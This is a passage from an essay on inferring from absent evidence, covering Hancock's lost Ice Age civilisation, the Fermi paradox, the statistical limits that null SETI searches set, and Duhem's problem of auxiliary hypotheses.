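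Dibble's evidence about metal was less convincing. Smelting releases lead into the air, and some of it falls on polar ice. He argued that ice cores contain pollution from ancient metalworking but show no sign of an Ice Age metal industry. Hancock later challenged this, with some justification. A 2018 study of Greenland ice tracked Roman lead pollution in detail, but it covers only the period from about 1100 BC to AD 800. A 1988 study of Antarctic ice and a 1996 study of Greenland ice do reach into the Ice Age, and both found that lead was sometimes much more abundant then than in the warmer period that followed. The researchers attributed the extra lead mainly to windblown dust, which was plentiful in the Ice Age.

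Dust also carries lead into the ice, so scientists can measure an element common in dust, such as aluminium, and check whether the ice contains more lead than that much dust would bring. Smelting on a Roman scale for many centuries would probably show up as an excess. A small industry might not, especially as the older studies tested short sections of ice with long gaps between them. If the civilisation Hancock proposes didn't smelt metal, a lack of excess lead is no evidence against it.

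Dibble misstated the number of known shipwrecks. He said there were three million, none of them from an Ice Age civilisation. But three million is UNESCO's estimate of how many wrecks lie *undiscovered* on the seabed, as World History Encyclopedia's *Top 5 'Deep-Dive' Virtual Shipwrecks* reports. Archaeologists have examined far fewer.

Even the correct number would not help much, because wooden boats rarely survive for so long. People had crossed the sea to Australia and New Guinea by about 50,000 years ago, and had probably reached Cyprus before the end of the Ice Age, but nobody has found any of their boats. The oldest known boat, a dugout canoe from the Netherlands, is about 10,000 years old. Hancock is therefore right that the lack of Ice Age wrecks doesn't show that nobody sailed. It would be somewhat stronger evidence against large ships carrying stone or pottery, since such cargo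 can outlast the ship.

Dibble also pointed out that archaeologists do search underwater and have found hunter-gatherer sites there. They know of thousands of submerged prehistoric sites around Europe. Ice Age paintings survive in Cosquer Cave, on the French coast, even though its entrance is now 37 metres below the sea. These finds show that rising water doesn't destroy everything. But most of the known submerged sites are in shallow water and date from after the Ice Age, so we can learn little from them about how thoroughly anyone has searched the coasts of 12,800 years ago, which now lie deeper.

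On land, the comparison with hunter-gatherers is stronger. Archaeologists have found thousands of Ice Age camps, many of them no more than a hearth, some bones and a scatter of stone flakes. If they can find traces of small groups who moved often and owned little, they should have a better chance of finding traces of people who stayed in one place and built in stone. During the debate, Hancock agreed that archaeologists had found no evidence of an advanced civilisation in what they had studied so far, so his case depended on what they hadn't studied.

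### How much of the world needs searching?

If a civilisation was widespread, archaeologists can learn a lot about it from a small share of the land, just as a pollster can estimate how a country of 50 million people will vote by asking a thousand of them. This matters because Hancock often asks what percentage of a region archaeologists have excavated, and the answer is usually tiny.

Suppose that they have examined 1% of the land where the civilisation might have lived, that they would recognise any settlement there, and that its *n* settlements were scattered at random. The chance that they would have found at least one is

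$$d = 1 - 0.99^n$$

| Number of settlements | Detection probability | Probability of the civilisation after finding nothing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 27% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% |

The share of land examined is the same in every row. Archaeologists have a better chance of finding settlements than this calculation suggests where they can predict where people would have settled, such as in river valleys. The chance is lower if the settlements were all in places that are hard to search. For example, if all 500 were on drowned coasts, and archaeologists had examined only 0.01% of those coasts, the detection probability would fall to about 5%.

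The hypothesis best fits the lack of ruins if the civilisation was confined to coasts that are now under water, but that version fits less well with the rest of Hancock's story. People who sailed the world would probably have gone up rivers and traded with the hunter-gatherers inland, whose camps archaeologists have found in large numbers. The survivors must also have lived on land that stayed above water, and if they taught people in the Near East or Mexico, they did so where archaeologists have been digging for more than a century.

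Farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, brought agriculture to western Europe, and archaeologists accept this because the farmers left traces along the way. They brought Near Eastern wheat, sheep and goats with them, and geneticists can identify their descendants. Hancock objects that archaeologists who accept this shouldn't be annoyed when he proposes that ideas spread, but the teachers in his hypothesis apparently brought no crops or animals from home. People in the Near East began by farming wheat and barley, people in China rice and millet, and people in Mexico maize and squash, all from plants that grew wild in their own regions.

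Hancock could avoid these problems by claiming less. A single coastal town with no metal, no farms and little trade might leave nothing that anyone has had a fair chance to find. It would also have a higher prior probability than a worldwide civilisation, because it differs less from what we already know about the period. But one isolated town can't explain why distant peoples share beliefs about the Milky Way, or who taught them to farm. Every reduction that makes the missing traces less surprising also removes some of Hancock's reasons for believing in the civilisation.

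Better records would help to settle how much the missing traces should count. The excavations that British archaeologists carry out before building work have produced a great deal of what Thomas and Darvill (2022) call "true-negative" evidence, which confirms that a piece of ground contains no archaeological remains. In *What haven't we found?*, they argue that archaeologists should change their recording systems and use this evidence alongside their finds. If a map shows only finds, readers can't tell whether archaeologists have searched an empty area carefully or never visited it.

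Digs at building sites are also a little more like a random sample, because developers choose where to build for their own reasons. The digs therefore test places where archaeologists would never have expected to find anything. Britain is a poor place to look for Hancock's civilisation, since ice covered much of it for part of the Ice Age, but similar records from warmer countries would give both sides better estimates of *d*.

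### When missing traces misled archaeologists

For much of the twentieth century, most archaeologists believed that the first Americans were the Clovis people, named after a town in New Mexico near which excavators had found their distinctive spear points. They had dug in many places and found no convincing sign of anyone earlier than about 13,500 years ago. Later discoveries overturned this view. In 2021, for example, researchers reported human footprints at White Sands, also in New Mexico, that they dated to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago. (Wallach also cites a claim that people broke mastodon bones in California 130,000 years ago, but many archaeologists doubt that humans were responsible.)

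According to Wallach, archaeologists moved too quickly from the absence of people at particular sites to their absence from two continents. That step needs its own argument, because the first Americans were probably few and often on the move, so most places would contain no trace of them even if archaeologists searched perfectly. Some excavators also reportedly stopped at Clovis layers because they expected nothing underneath. An accepted theory can therefore make evidence against it less likely to be found, and the lack of finds then seems to confirm the theory.

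Hancock can reasonably use this history against overconfident archaeologists. But it doesn't show that they could have missed a civilisation as easily, because they missed small groups of hunter-gatherers, and they eventually found even those.

Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, is a more surprising case. About 11,600 years ago, its builders put up carved stone pillars, some more than five metres tall, in round enclosures. Many archaeologists had assumed that people built monuments on this scale only after taking up farming, but hunter-gatherers began Göbekli Tepe, as Hancock himself accepts.

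Archaeologists had already visited the site in the 1960s. Hancock recounts that they found Stone Age flints there and saw pieces of finely cut stone sticking out of the hill, but thought the stonework was too good for the Stone Age and took it for Byzantine. Decades later, the German archaeologist Klaus Schmidt realised what the site was. The traces had survived and people had looked in the right place, so the search failed at the last step, recognition. Estimates of *d* should allow for failures of recognition, particularly when a find would contradict what the searchers believe.

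Hancock calls Göbekli Tepe a "game changer", partly because farming appeared in the region while people were still using the site. He suspects that someone introduced it. But he also says that the stone enclosures were the end of a regional process that began at the start of the Younger Dryas. If local people had been developing this way of life for a thousand years, they had less need of teachers. Since Schmidt's team began digging, excavators have found what we would expect hunter-gatherers to leave, including stone tools and the bones of wild animals. Most of the site is still underground and could contain something unexpected. So far, though, excavations have shown that hunter-gatherers could do more than archaeologists thought, which weakens the argument that only a lost civilisation can explain impressive early buildings.

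Archaeologists have also been surprised by finds in the Amazon. In 2024 they described a network of towns in Ecuador's Upano Valley, which they had mapped by scanning the forest from the air with lasers. Trees had hidden the evidence, and archaeologists had underestimated how many people the rainforest could support, so Hancock is right that a lack of known ruins in unscanned forest means little. But people began building these towns about 2,500 years ago, which is about 10,000 years too late for them to belong to his civilisation.

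### Missing objects and missing abilities

Wallach accepts that archaeologists shouldn't always treat missing traces as evidence that something didn't exist. Wood, leather and papyrus usually decay. Nomads leave little behind because they carry little, and in southern Africa archaeologists have failed to find the camps of Khoe herders even in areas where written records place them. Beliefs are even harder to detect. Archaeologists often take objects buried with the dead as a sign of belief in an afterlife, but early Christians believed in one and buried their dead without such objects. If Hancock claimed only that Ice Age people shared a story about the soul's journey along the Milky Way, the absence of ruins would hardly count against that claim.

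Researchers who study human intelligence have argued about a similar problem. Many treat beads, pigments and carvings as evidence that ancient people could think symbolically, and some treat the absence of such objects as evidence that earlier people could not. In a 2025 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes challenged this reasoning by examining the possessions of three present-day African hunter-gatherer peoples, the Hadza, the G//ana and the Mbuti. These peoples think symbolically as much as anyone else does, but they own few things, most of which would rot, and archaeologists would struggle to recognise the durable ones as symbolic. An excavator who found their camps thousands of years from now could easily underestimate their capacity for symbolic thought.

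The journal published 21 commentaries alongside the article. One agreed that the warning was important but argued that researchers should start from the hypothesis that an extinct species lacked a particular mental ability when there is no evidence that it had one. It also argued that inferences from absence can be sound and useful as a research strategy.

This default has some merit as a research strategy, because it gives researchers something definite to test and a single clear find can overturn it. It is a weaker guide to what to believe. If hunter-gatherers with modern minds would usually leave no recognisable symbols, then *d* is low and finding none should barely change anyone's opinion. Someone who still thinks the species lacked the ability must be relying on other evidence, such as its anatomy, or on the default itself.

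Archaeologists can doubt Hancock's civilisation without that default, because towns are much more likely to leave traces than thoughts are. They can also doubt it without thinking that Ice Age people were less intelligent than we are. The Hadza and the Mbuti have the same mental abilities as people who live in cities, and their ancestors lived without cities for thousands of years. It is therefore much less puzzling than Hancock suggests that our species lived without cities for most of its 300,000 years.

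## What does the silence of the sky show about distant civilisations?

People who say the sky is silent may mean that no aliens have come here, or that astronomers have found no signals from them. These are separate null results. Machines that arrived a billion years ago might still be in the Solar System, so a visit at almost any time could have left a trace. A radio signal leaves no remains, so astronomers can find one only if it reaches Earth while a suitable telescope is pointing the right way. Writers often call either absence the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

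### Nobody has come here

Michael Hart's 1975 paper starts from what he called "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. His argument has four steps:

1. If the Galaxy had produced many other civilisations, at least one would have learned to travel between stars and kept on colonising.
2. That civilisation would have had time to reach Earth, and would still be here.
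3. There are no aliens on Earth.
4. So the Galaxy has probably produced few other civilisations, if any.

To support the second step, Hart imagined ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and colonies that send out ships of their own. The settlers would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, or perhaps twice that if they rested between voyages. The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. He defended the first step by arguing that the usual explanations for the absence of aliens, such as a loss of interest in travel or self-destruction, would have to apply to every civilisation throughout its history, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy.

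In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone leaves home:

1. A civilisation that can send messages between stars will soon be able to build a probe that copies itself from local materials.
2. It would launch at least one, because one is enough and the copies cost it nothing.
3. The copies would reach every star in the Galaxy within about 300 million years.
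4. There are no such probes in the Solar System.
5. So the Galaxy contains no other civilisation that has had time to do this.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in a 1983 paper that called this way of thinking "solipsist". They had already modelled settlement as slow diffusion, with colonists moving on only as their planets fill up. In that model, a civilisation whose population hardly grew could take billions of years to cross the Galaxy. They also argued that no sensible civilisation would build machines that copy themselves without limit, because the copies might eventually consume much of the Galaxy's matter. If any such machines escaped control, they argued, other civilisations would destroy them.

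The argument from slow growth is stronger than the one from good sense, because slow growth could apply to every civilisation. The argument from good sense fails if even one civilisation in the Galaxy is reckless, which is the weakness Hart had identified. If others had hunted down the probes everywhere, they would have had to travel across the Galaxy themselves, and we would have to explain why we haven't seen them.

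In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar question whether alien visitors would still be here. (SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Humans have been able to fly to any part of the Earth within days for decades, yet most places on its surface show no obvious sign of people. Aliens might likewise have passed through the Solar System without settling. Hart could instead claim that there are no alien machines anywhere near the Sun, but Wright's earlier objection that little searching has been done applies to that claim.

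A little arithmetic shows which hypotheses Hart's argument damages. Suppose that *n* civilisations arose early enough to reach us, and that each had an independent chance *c* of leaving something here that we would have noticed. The probability that we would have noticed nothing is

$$(1-c)^n$$

If *c* is one in a thousand, this probability is 99% for ten civilisations, 37% for a thousand and less than 0.01% for ten thousand. The absence of visitors is therefore strong evidence against a crowded Galaxy but hardly any evidence against a sparse one. But the chances aren't independent, because travel between stars may be impractical for everyone. That possibility limits the strength of this evidence, just as the possibility that a catastrophe destroyed every ruin limits the evidence from an absence of ruins.

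### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Neither side could prove its case, so each relied on a presumption that seemed to put the burden of proof on the other. Sagan and Newman presumed that humans are typical. Astronomers had learned that the Earth is not the centre of the Solar System and that the Sun is not the centre of the Galaxy, so anyone who says that we are the Galaxy's only civilisation seems to be making the extraordinary claim. Hart and Tipler presumed that the simplest explanation for seeing nobody is that nobody is there. On their view, anyone who believes in aliens has to support an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that explains why the aliens haven't turned up. One example is the zoo hypothesis, which holds that they are deliberately leaving us alone.

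Both presumptions are weak. The Earth may be ordinary in size, age and temperature and still have had extraordinary luck, just as a lottery winner may be an ordinary person. "Nobody is there" is a simple statement, but Hart and Tipler can infer it from Fact A only by making assumptions about what aliens can build, what they want and how long they stay. Pigliucci and Boudry's rule doesn't assign the burden here either, because what both sides already know doesn't settle whose claim is less plausible.

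### How much of the sky have astronomers searched?

Sagan and Newman wanted astronomers to settle the matter by looking for signals. Hart had called an extensive radio search probably a waste of time and money.

Wright and colleagues estimated how much of that search astronomers had completed by 2018. They imagined a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for a signal's position in space, and one each for its power, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and repetition rate. It includes transmitters within about 33,000 light years that broadcast at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, repeat their signals at least once a year and are at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico (about 10<sup>13</sup> watts, measured as if it shone equally in all directions). The searches they counted covered 6 × 10<sup>-18</sup> of this volume. If the haystack were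 the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, an amount between the volumes of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In 2010 the astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues compared the search up to then to a single glass of seawater. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their range as 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or 3 billion.

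All these shares are tiny, but none of them is a detection probability. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack calculation ignores how likely signals are in each region, so much of the volume could have little or no chance of containing any. The calculation also gives a great deal of weight to high frequencies. A search that covers a tiny share of the volume may still have a good chance of success, just as someone looking for lost keys may have a good chance of finding them by checking only the hall table.

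The fraction of the haystack searched also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. One of the surveys in the total, by the Breakthrough Listen project, observed 692 nearby stars and covered less than a millionth of a millionth of a millionth of the haystack. But it was an essentially complete search of those stars for Arecibo-like transmitters sending a continuous, narrowband signal between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz when the astronomers looked. It could not rule out weaker transmitters, even very common ones. According to Wright and colleagues, its results are compatible with one-megawatt beacons scattered through space about a light year apart, closer together than the stars around us.

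Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports on 70,857 stars observed with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search picked up more than 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology. Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, used existing observations to re-estimate how many stars had been searched. A telescope pointed at one star also receives signals from everything behind it, and a model of the Galaxy suggested that 1,229 Breakthrough Listen pointings had taken in about 6.2 million stars. An earlier count from a star catalogue had found only 288,315.

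Both of those projects concern narrowband signals, which concentrate their power within a few hertz and which no known natural source produces. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over wide bands. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for such wideband emission within about 326 light years and found no convincing transmitter, although natural flares make many stars hard to judge. For a typical star in the sample, the search could have missed any transmitter fainter than 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> watts per hertz. Croft cites an estimate of about 400 watts per hertz for all of Earth's radio leakage, so a civilisation like ours would have been a million times too faint to detect.

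Other astronomers are guessing where signals are most likely to be. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, searched the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun. Aliens in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, and might send us a message at that moment because they know we could work out when to listen. The team observed for three nights with the Allen Telescope Array in California and found nothing. Two large earlier surveys had probably spent about 0.0004% of their time on this part of the sky, so if aliens do time their messages this way, those surveys had almost no chance of receiving one.

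Even if all this work had multiplied the 2018 total by a thousand, astronomers would have covered only 6 × 10<sup>-15</sup> of the haystack. We can better judge what they have learned by asking which populations of transmitters they would probably have noticed.

### The limit that a null result sets

Suppose that astronomers examine *N* stars, that a share *f* of all stars have a civilisation, and that the search has a probability *s* of detecting a civilisation at any star that has one. The chance of a detection at a star picked at random is *fs*, so the chance of finding nothing at all is

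$$(1-fs)^N \approx e^{-Nfs}$$

To find the largest share that is reasonably compatible with the null result, statisticians often ask which value of *f* would give only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *Nfs* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit is therefore

$$f \approx \frac{3}{Ns}$$

Margot uses the same formula, with *s* as the efficiency of the software multiplied by the fraction of the time the transmitter is pointing at Earth. For a perfect search, the formula becomes the "rule of three", which appears in a 1971 NASA design study.

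| Detection probability *s* | Limit from 1,000 stars | Limit from 50,000 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | None | 6% |

If *s* is 0.01, a search of a thousand stars that finds nothing can't exclude civilisations at nearly one star in three. If *s* is 0.001, every star could have one and astronomers would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

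Researchers can measure the part of *s* that depends on their own methods. Margot reports that his group added 10,000 artificial signals to its data, much like burying replica tools for a survey team to find, and that its software recovered 94% of them. The group then imitated a widely used processing method that averages many readings. This method works badly for signals that drift in frequency, such as those from a transmitter on a spinning planet. The method recovered only 5.7% of the signals with the fastest drift tested and 25.3% of those drifting about a quarter as fast.

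The published limits on how many stars have detectable transmitters are low. Margot concludes that fewer than 0.0063% of stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that his search could detect. Mason and colleagues set the limit at about 0.001% within roughly 8,000 light years, for signals with almost no frequency drift. If their search had caught only 5.7% of the signals, the limit would rise to about 0.018%, which is still low.

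However, these limits apply only to transmitters that are always on, always detectable from Earth, and thousands of times more powerful than Arecibo's radar. If each such transmitter points at us only 1% of the time, Margot's limit becomes 0.63%. If also only one civilisation in a hundred builds one, the limit on civilisations becomes 63%. Astronomers know far less about how aliens behave than about how many stars there are, and observing more stars does little to reduce that uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that no civilisation ever transmits in this way, the likelihood ratio of a null result can't fall below 0.5, even if astronomers observe every star in the Galaxy.

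Even a weak limit is worth having. Wright and colleagues recall an early solar neutrino experiment that was far too insensitive to detect the expected particles. A reviewer compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that the first people to try this did learn something about the Moon.

### How many signals could astronomers have missed?

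If the share of stars with transmitters were above the 95% limit, the search would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. This is different from a 95% probability that the share is below the limit, which we can't calculate without a prior, as in the case of the blood test that matched a defendant.

In *Bayesian approach to SETI*, Grimaldi and Marcy (2018) use a prior to estimate *k*, the average number of radio signals crossing the Earth from the whole Galaxy. They model each transmission as a shell of radio waves that spreads out from its star at the speed of light. The thickness of the shell depends on how long the transmission lasted, and the Earth may be inside the shell or outside it. Since nobody knows even roughly how large *k* is, they give equal prior probability to each tenfold range, so that *k* is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. A prior that treated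 every value equally would put almost all of its probability on very large numbers, even though it sounds more neutral.

If a survey of the whole sky would pick up a fraction *p* of the signals crossing the Earth, the probability that it finds nothing is

$$e^{-pk}$$

For transmitters like Arecibo's and a survey that reaches 500 light years, *p* is only about 0.00001. Even if 100 signals were crossing the Earth, the survey would have a 99.9% chance of missing them all, because nearly all would come from farther away. In the model, finding no signals lowers the probability that *k* is at least 1 from about 46% to 33%, a Bayes factor of about 0.6 (a likelihood ratio averaged over the unknown quantities, here the exact value of *k*).

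We would learn much more from detecting a signal than from failing to detect one, as with Sober's missing fossils. If we found nothing within 1,000 light years, there would still be a probability of more than 10% that over 100 signals typically cross the Earth. To rule out such signals with reasonable confidence, astronomers would have to search the whole sky out to about 40,000 light years, with telescopes thousands of times more sensitive than those of 2018. A single detection within 1,000 light years would make it almost certain that there were more than 100 others.

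Grimaldi and Marcy chose the smallest value of *k* that they would consider so that the model would start out close to undecided. The 33% depends on that choice and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the odds that signals are reaching us. Someone who allowed *k* to be much smaller would begin and end with a lower probability. The model does establish how little a person should change their mind after a search of our own neighbourhood.

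Some astronomers already draw a stronger conclusion from the silence. Chaisson (2014), in *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"*, supports the search but argues that more than five decades of it should be enough to infer something about how common long-lived civilisations are. He concludes that there are probably very few at any one time. A null result is evidence for this, but the number of years searched is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is. Fifty years of searching with *p* at 0.00001 would be much less informative than one night with *p* at 0.5.

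Surveys of planets may yield firmer conclusions than searches for signals, because astronomers can choose a sample and check each planet for the same feature. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) examined how many planets future telescopes would have to check for life or habitable conditions, though not for civilisations. They tried five priors, from optimistic to extremely pessimistic, and found that the choice made relatively little difference after 20 to 50 perfect null results. About 40 such results would show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 20% of such planets have the feature, and about 80 would lower that limit to 10%. The formula above gives similar numbers if the 3 is replaced by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. One proposed space telescope might examine only six suitable planets in its basic design, and if all six were lifeless, the limit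 would be 57%.

Mistakes would weaken these conclusions. If astronomers are wrong about 20% of the planets they call lifeless, Angerhausen and colleagues find that the estimate cannot fall below 20%, however many planets are examined. This is a worst case, because it assumes that a fifth of the sample really has life. If astronomers instead miss life on a fifth of the planets that have it, *s* is 0.8 and the limit rises by only a quarter.

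A survey that found no life on the planets it examined would also set a weak upper limit on how common civilisations are, assuming that civilisations begin on planets with life. If the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets and the survey showed that at most 10% of them have life, up to a billion could still have it, and nobody knows what share of those would produce technology.

### Where do the priors come from?

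When Frank Drake and his colleagues first discussed the Drake equation, they thought the Galaxy might have between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations. Their range came mostly from guesses about how long civilisations last, and they were fairly optimistic about how often life and intelligence arise.

In 2016, Frank and Sullivan avoided those guesses by calculating how improbable technology would have to be for humans to be the only species that ever developed it. They divided one by the estimated number of habitable-zone planets and called the result the "pessimism line". For our Galaxy alone, it is about one in 60 billion.

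Despite the line's name, a person needn't be especially pessimistic to put the real probability below it, because multiplying probabilities easily produces very small ones. If a planet needs eight independent, unlikely events to get from chemistry to radio telescopes, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the overall probability is one in 10<sup>24</sup>, the bottom of Frank and Sullivan's range for the whole observable universe.

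In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that people find the silence surprising largely because they put single numbers into the Drake equation. In their example, nine unknown factors are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives a one in a billion chance of a civilisation at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>-44</sup>.

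But we don't know that every factor is 0.1. If we draw each one at random from its range and repeat this many times, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. A few galaxies with thousands of civilisations raise the average, while the expected number is below nine in half of the cases. Using a single number for each factor ignores the possibility that several are very small at once.

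Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then used distributions meant to reflect what scientists know about each factor. They put the probability that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The higher figures come from giving more weight to the absence of visible aliens, so using one of them as a prior and then updating on the silence would count the same evidence twice.

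These percentages depend heavily on how easily life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors allowed this factor to vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, including values so low that life would almost never begin. A critic can reasonably object that nobody has measured how much probability those low values deserve, and that a narrower distribution would make us less likely to be alone. The factors might also be linked, for example if planets that are good for life are good for intelligence too. So we shouldn't treat 53% as a measurement. The argument succeeds against anyone who says that the Galaxy *must* be full of civilisations, because that person needs a reason to exclude the low values. It works equally well against Hart and Tipler's confidence that the silence needs a special explanation, because if there was a good chance of an empty Galaxy, silence is about what we should have expected.

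### What could we have observed?

One of the priors that Angerhausen and colleagues tried counts the Solar System as evidence, with life on Earth and none on Venus or Mars. This prior suggests that life is quite common, but they warn that the prior is biased, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because observers could not have seen some of the possible outcomes. In the same way, a net that lets through every fish shorter than ten inches will catch only long fish, even if the lake is full of short ones.

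Philosophers disagree about what someone should conclude from their own survival when they could not have observed their own death. Suppose that a dozen marksmen fire at a prisoner and he survives. If they meant to miss, he was certain to survive. If they meant to kill him, say he had one chance in a million. His survival seems to be overwhelming evidence that they meant to miss, but Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that it is evidence for a bystander and not for the prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed that he was dead, so given that he observes anything, he was certain to observe that he was alive on either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio for him is 1.

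Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that this can't be right, since the prisoner and the bystander know the same facts. The prisoner should take into account that *if* he observes anything, he will observe that he is alive, but the bystander knows that too, and it doesn't make survival any more likely. Sober had assumed that the prisoner would be around to observe something, which is what needed explaining. Sober later accepted that the prisoner can learn from his survival, because he was alive before the shots and could have worked out then how likely each outcome was. He maintained that nobody was in that position before the universe acquired its physical laws.

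Sober's later view is helpful for thinking about the Earth. Nobody picked out the Earth in advance and then waited to see whether it would produce a civilisation. We are interested in it because it did. It is as if a million prisoners had each faced a squad that misses once in a million times, and we had interviewed only a survivor. As long as the universe has enough planets for someone to exist somewhere, those people will find that their own planet has a civilisation, whether civilisations are common or extremely rare. The fact that we exist is therefore poor support for Sagan and Newman's presumption that we are typical. (Some philosophers disagree, and think that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.)

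The same effect weakens Hart's argument. Robin Hanson and colleagues proposed in 2021 that some civilisations expand quickly, transform the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If so, every species will find the planet it evolved on unoccupied, because it would not have evolved there otherwise. Fact A would then be just as certain in a universe with many of these civilisations as in one with none. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that we might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

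They proposed this for a separate reason. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so if advanced life could arise at any time, most of it should arise long after today, and humans would be surprisingly early. Expanding civilisations would explain this, because advanced life could arise only before they had filled all the empty planets. But humans are early only if planets around the longest-lived stars, which are small and dim, can produce advanced life. The argument also treats us as a random example of all the civilisations that will ever exist, which again presumes that humans are typical.

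The selection effect applies only to visitors who would have stopped us from evolving. A small probe on the Moon would not have threatened our existence, so Tipler can still count the absence of probes as evidence if someone searches for them properly. The effect also doesn't apply to the time since people began keeping records. Like the prisoner before the shots, people 5,000 years ago could have estimated the chance of an arrival. But if settlers reach a typical planet once every 100 million years, the chance that none would come in 5,000 years is 99.995%, so their absence since then provides almost no evidence.

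We could also exist and see transformed regions far away, as long as their light reached us before their inhabitants did. A civilisation that started 100 million light years away and expanded at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for 100 million years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about a million. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer from the empty sky that these civilisations must expand very fast, or else that the regions they occupy are hard to recognise. Astronomers have begun to look for the most obvious such regions, and Wright and colleagues describe a search for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies. It found no galaxy where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. That counts against civilisations that use that much, but one that used half of its galaxy's starlight could have escaped notice.

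## Can a hypothesis that explains away every missing trace still be tested?

Anyone who believes in an unobserved civilisation can add an auxiliary hypothesis to explain why nobody has seen it. Perhaps a cataclysm destroyed its cities, the sea covered them, or archaeologists found the remains and suppressed them.

Scientists who doubt that such civilisations existed also propose explanations of this kind. Schmidt and Frank describe a paradox. We would expect an industrial society to leave more traces the longer it lasted, but it could probably last only by becoming more sustainable, and the more sustainable it became, the fewer traces it would leave. Its footprint might therefore stop growing quite early. This is a good reason to expect few traces from its later centuries, but not from the period when it still burned coal.

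In 1973, the astronomer John Ball proposed a similar explanation for why we have found no sign of aliens. According to his zoo hypothesis, they are deliberately leaving us alone.

### Which assumption is wrong?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction that divers will find ruins on a stretch of seabed assumes that a lost civilisation existed, that its people lived there, that they built in stone, and that the mud over the ruins is thin enough to search. If the divers find nothing, at least one assumption is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not indicate which one ought to be changed".

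The philosopher Larry Laudan put this more formally. Let H be the hypothesis, A the auxiliary hypotheses, and O the observation that they jointly predict:

$$(H \text{ and } A) \Rightarrow O$$

If a predicted trace is missing, we can conclude only that the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions used to make the prediction are not all true. Laudan (1965) argues in *Grünbaum on "The Duhemian Argument"* that this doesn't conclusively refute the hypothesis unless somebody proves that there is no "hypothesis saver", meaning a different auxiliary assumption that reconciles the hypothesis with what happened. This is a very heavy burden of proof, because an archaeologist could refute a lost civilisation only by ruling out every assumption that could explain the missing ruins. Pigliucci and Boudry accept the logic but say that there must be a limit in practice, because people can almost always rescue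 a hypothesis by changing the auxiliary assumptions.

Laudan was replying to Adolf Grünbaum, who had objected in *The Duhemian Argument* that nobody can guarantee in advance that some new auxiliary assumption will save a theory. A trivial one always exists, since a person could adopt "the divers will find nothing", but one with real content has to be found in each case. Laudan thought Duhem would have agreed. On his reading, Duhem let physicists look for such an assumption, but held that if a thorough search turned up none, they should give up the whole theory without concluding that every hypothesis in it was false.

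Grünbaum's objection doesn't help much against hypotheses about lost civilisations, because "something destroyed the ruins" has real content and is easy to think of. We need to know how probable such destruction is.

Probabilities also show how two reasonable people can blame different assumptions for the same failure. Suppose a believer is 90% sure that a civilisation existed, and a sceptic gives it a 1% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that its traces, if it left any, would have survived and been found by now. When no traces are found, the believer's confidence in the civilisation falls only to 82%, but her confidence that traces would have survived and been found falls from 50% to 9%. The sceptic's confidence in the civilisation falls to 0.5%, and his confidence that traces would have survived and been found stays at almost 50%.

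*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that people can keep a belief in this way for purely rational reasons. However, the believer's earlier confidence that the civilisation existed is the main reason she now thinks its traces perished or remain hidden, so she can't use that conclusion to persuade the sceptic.

### What an explanation costs

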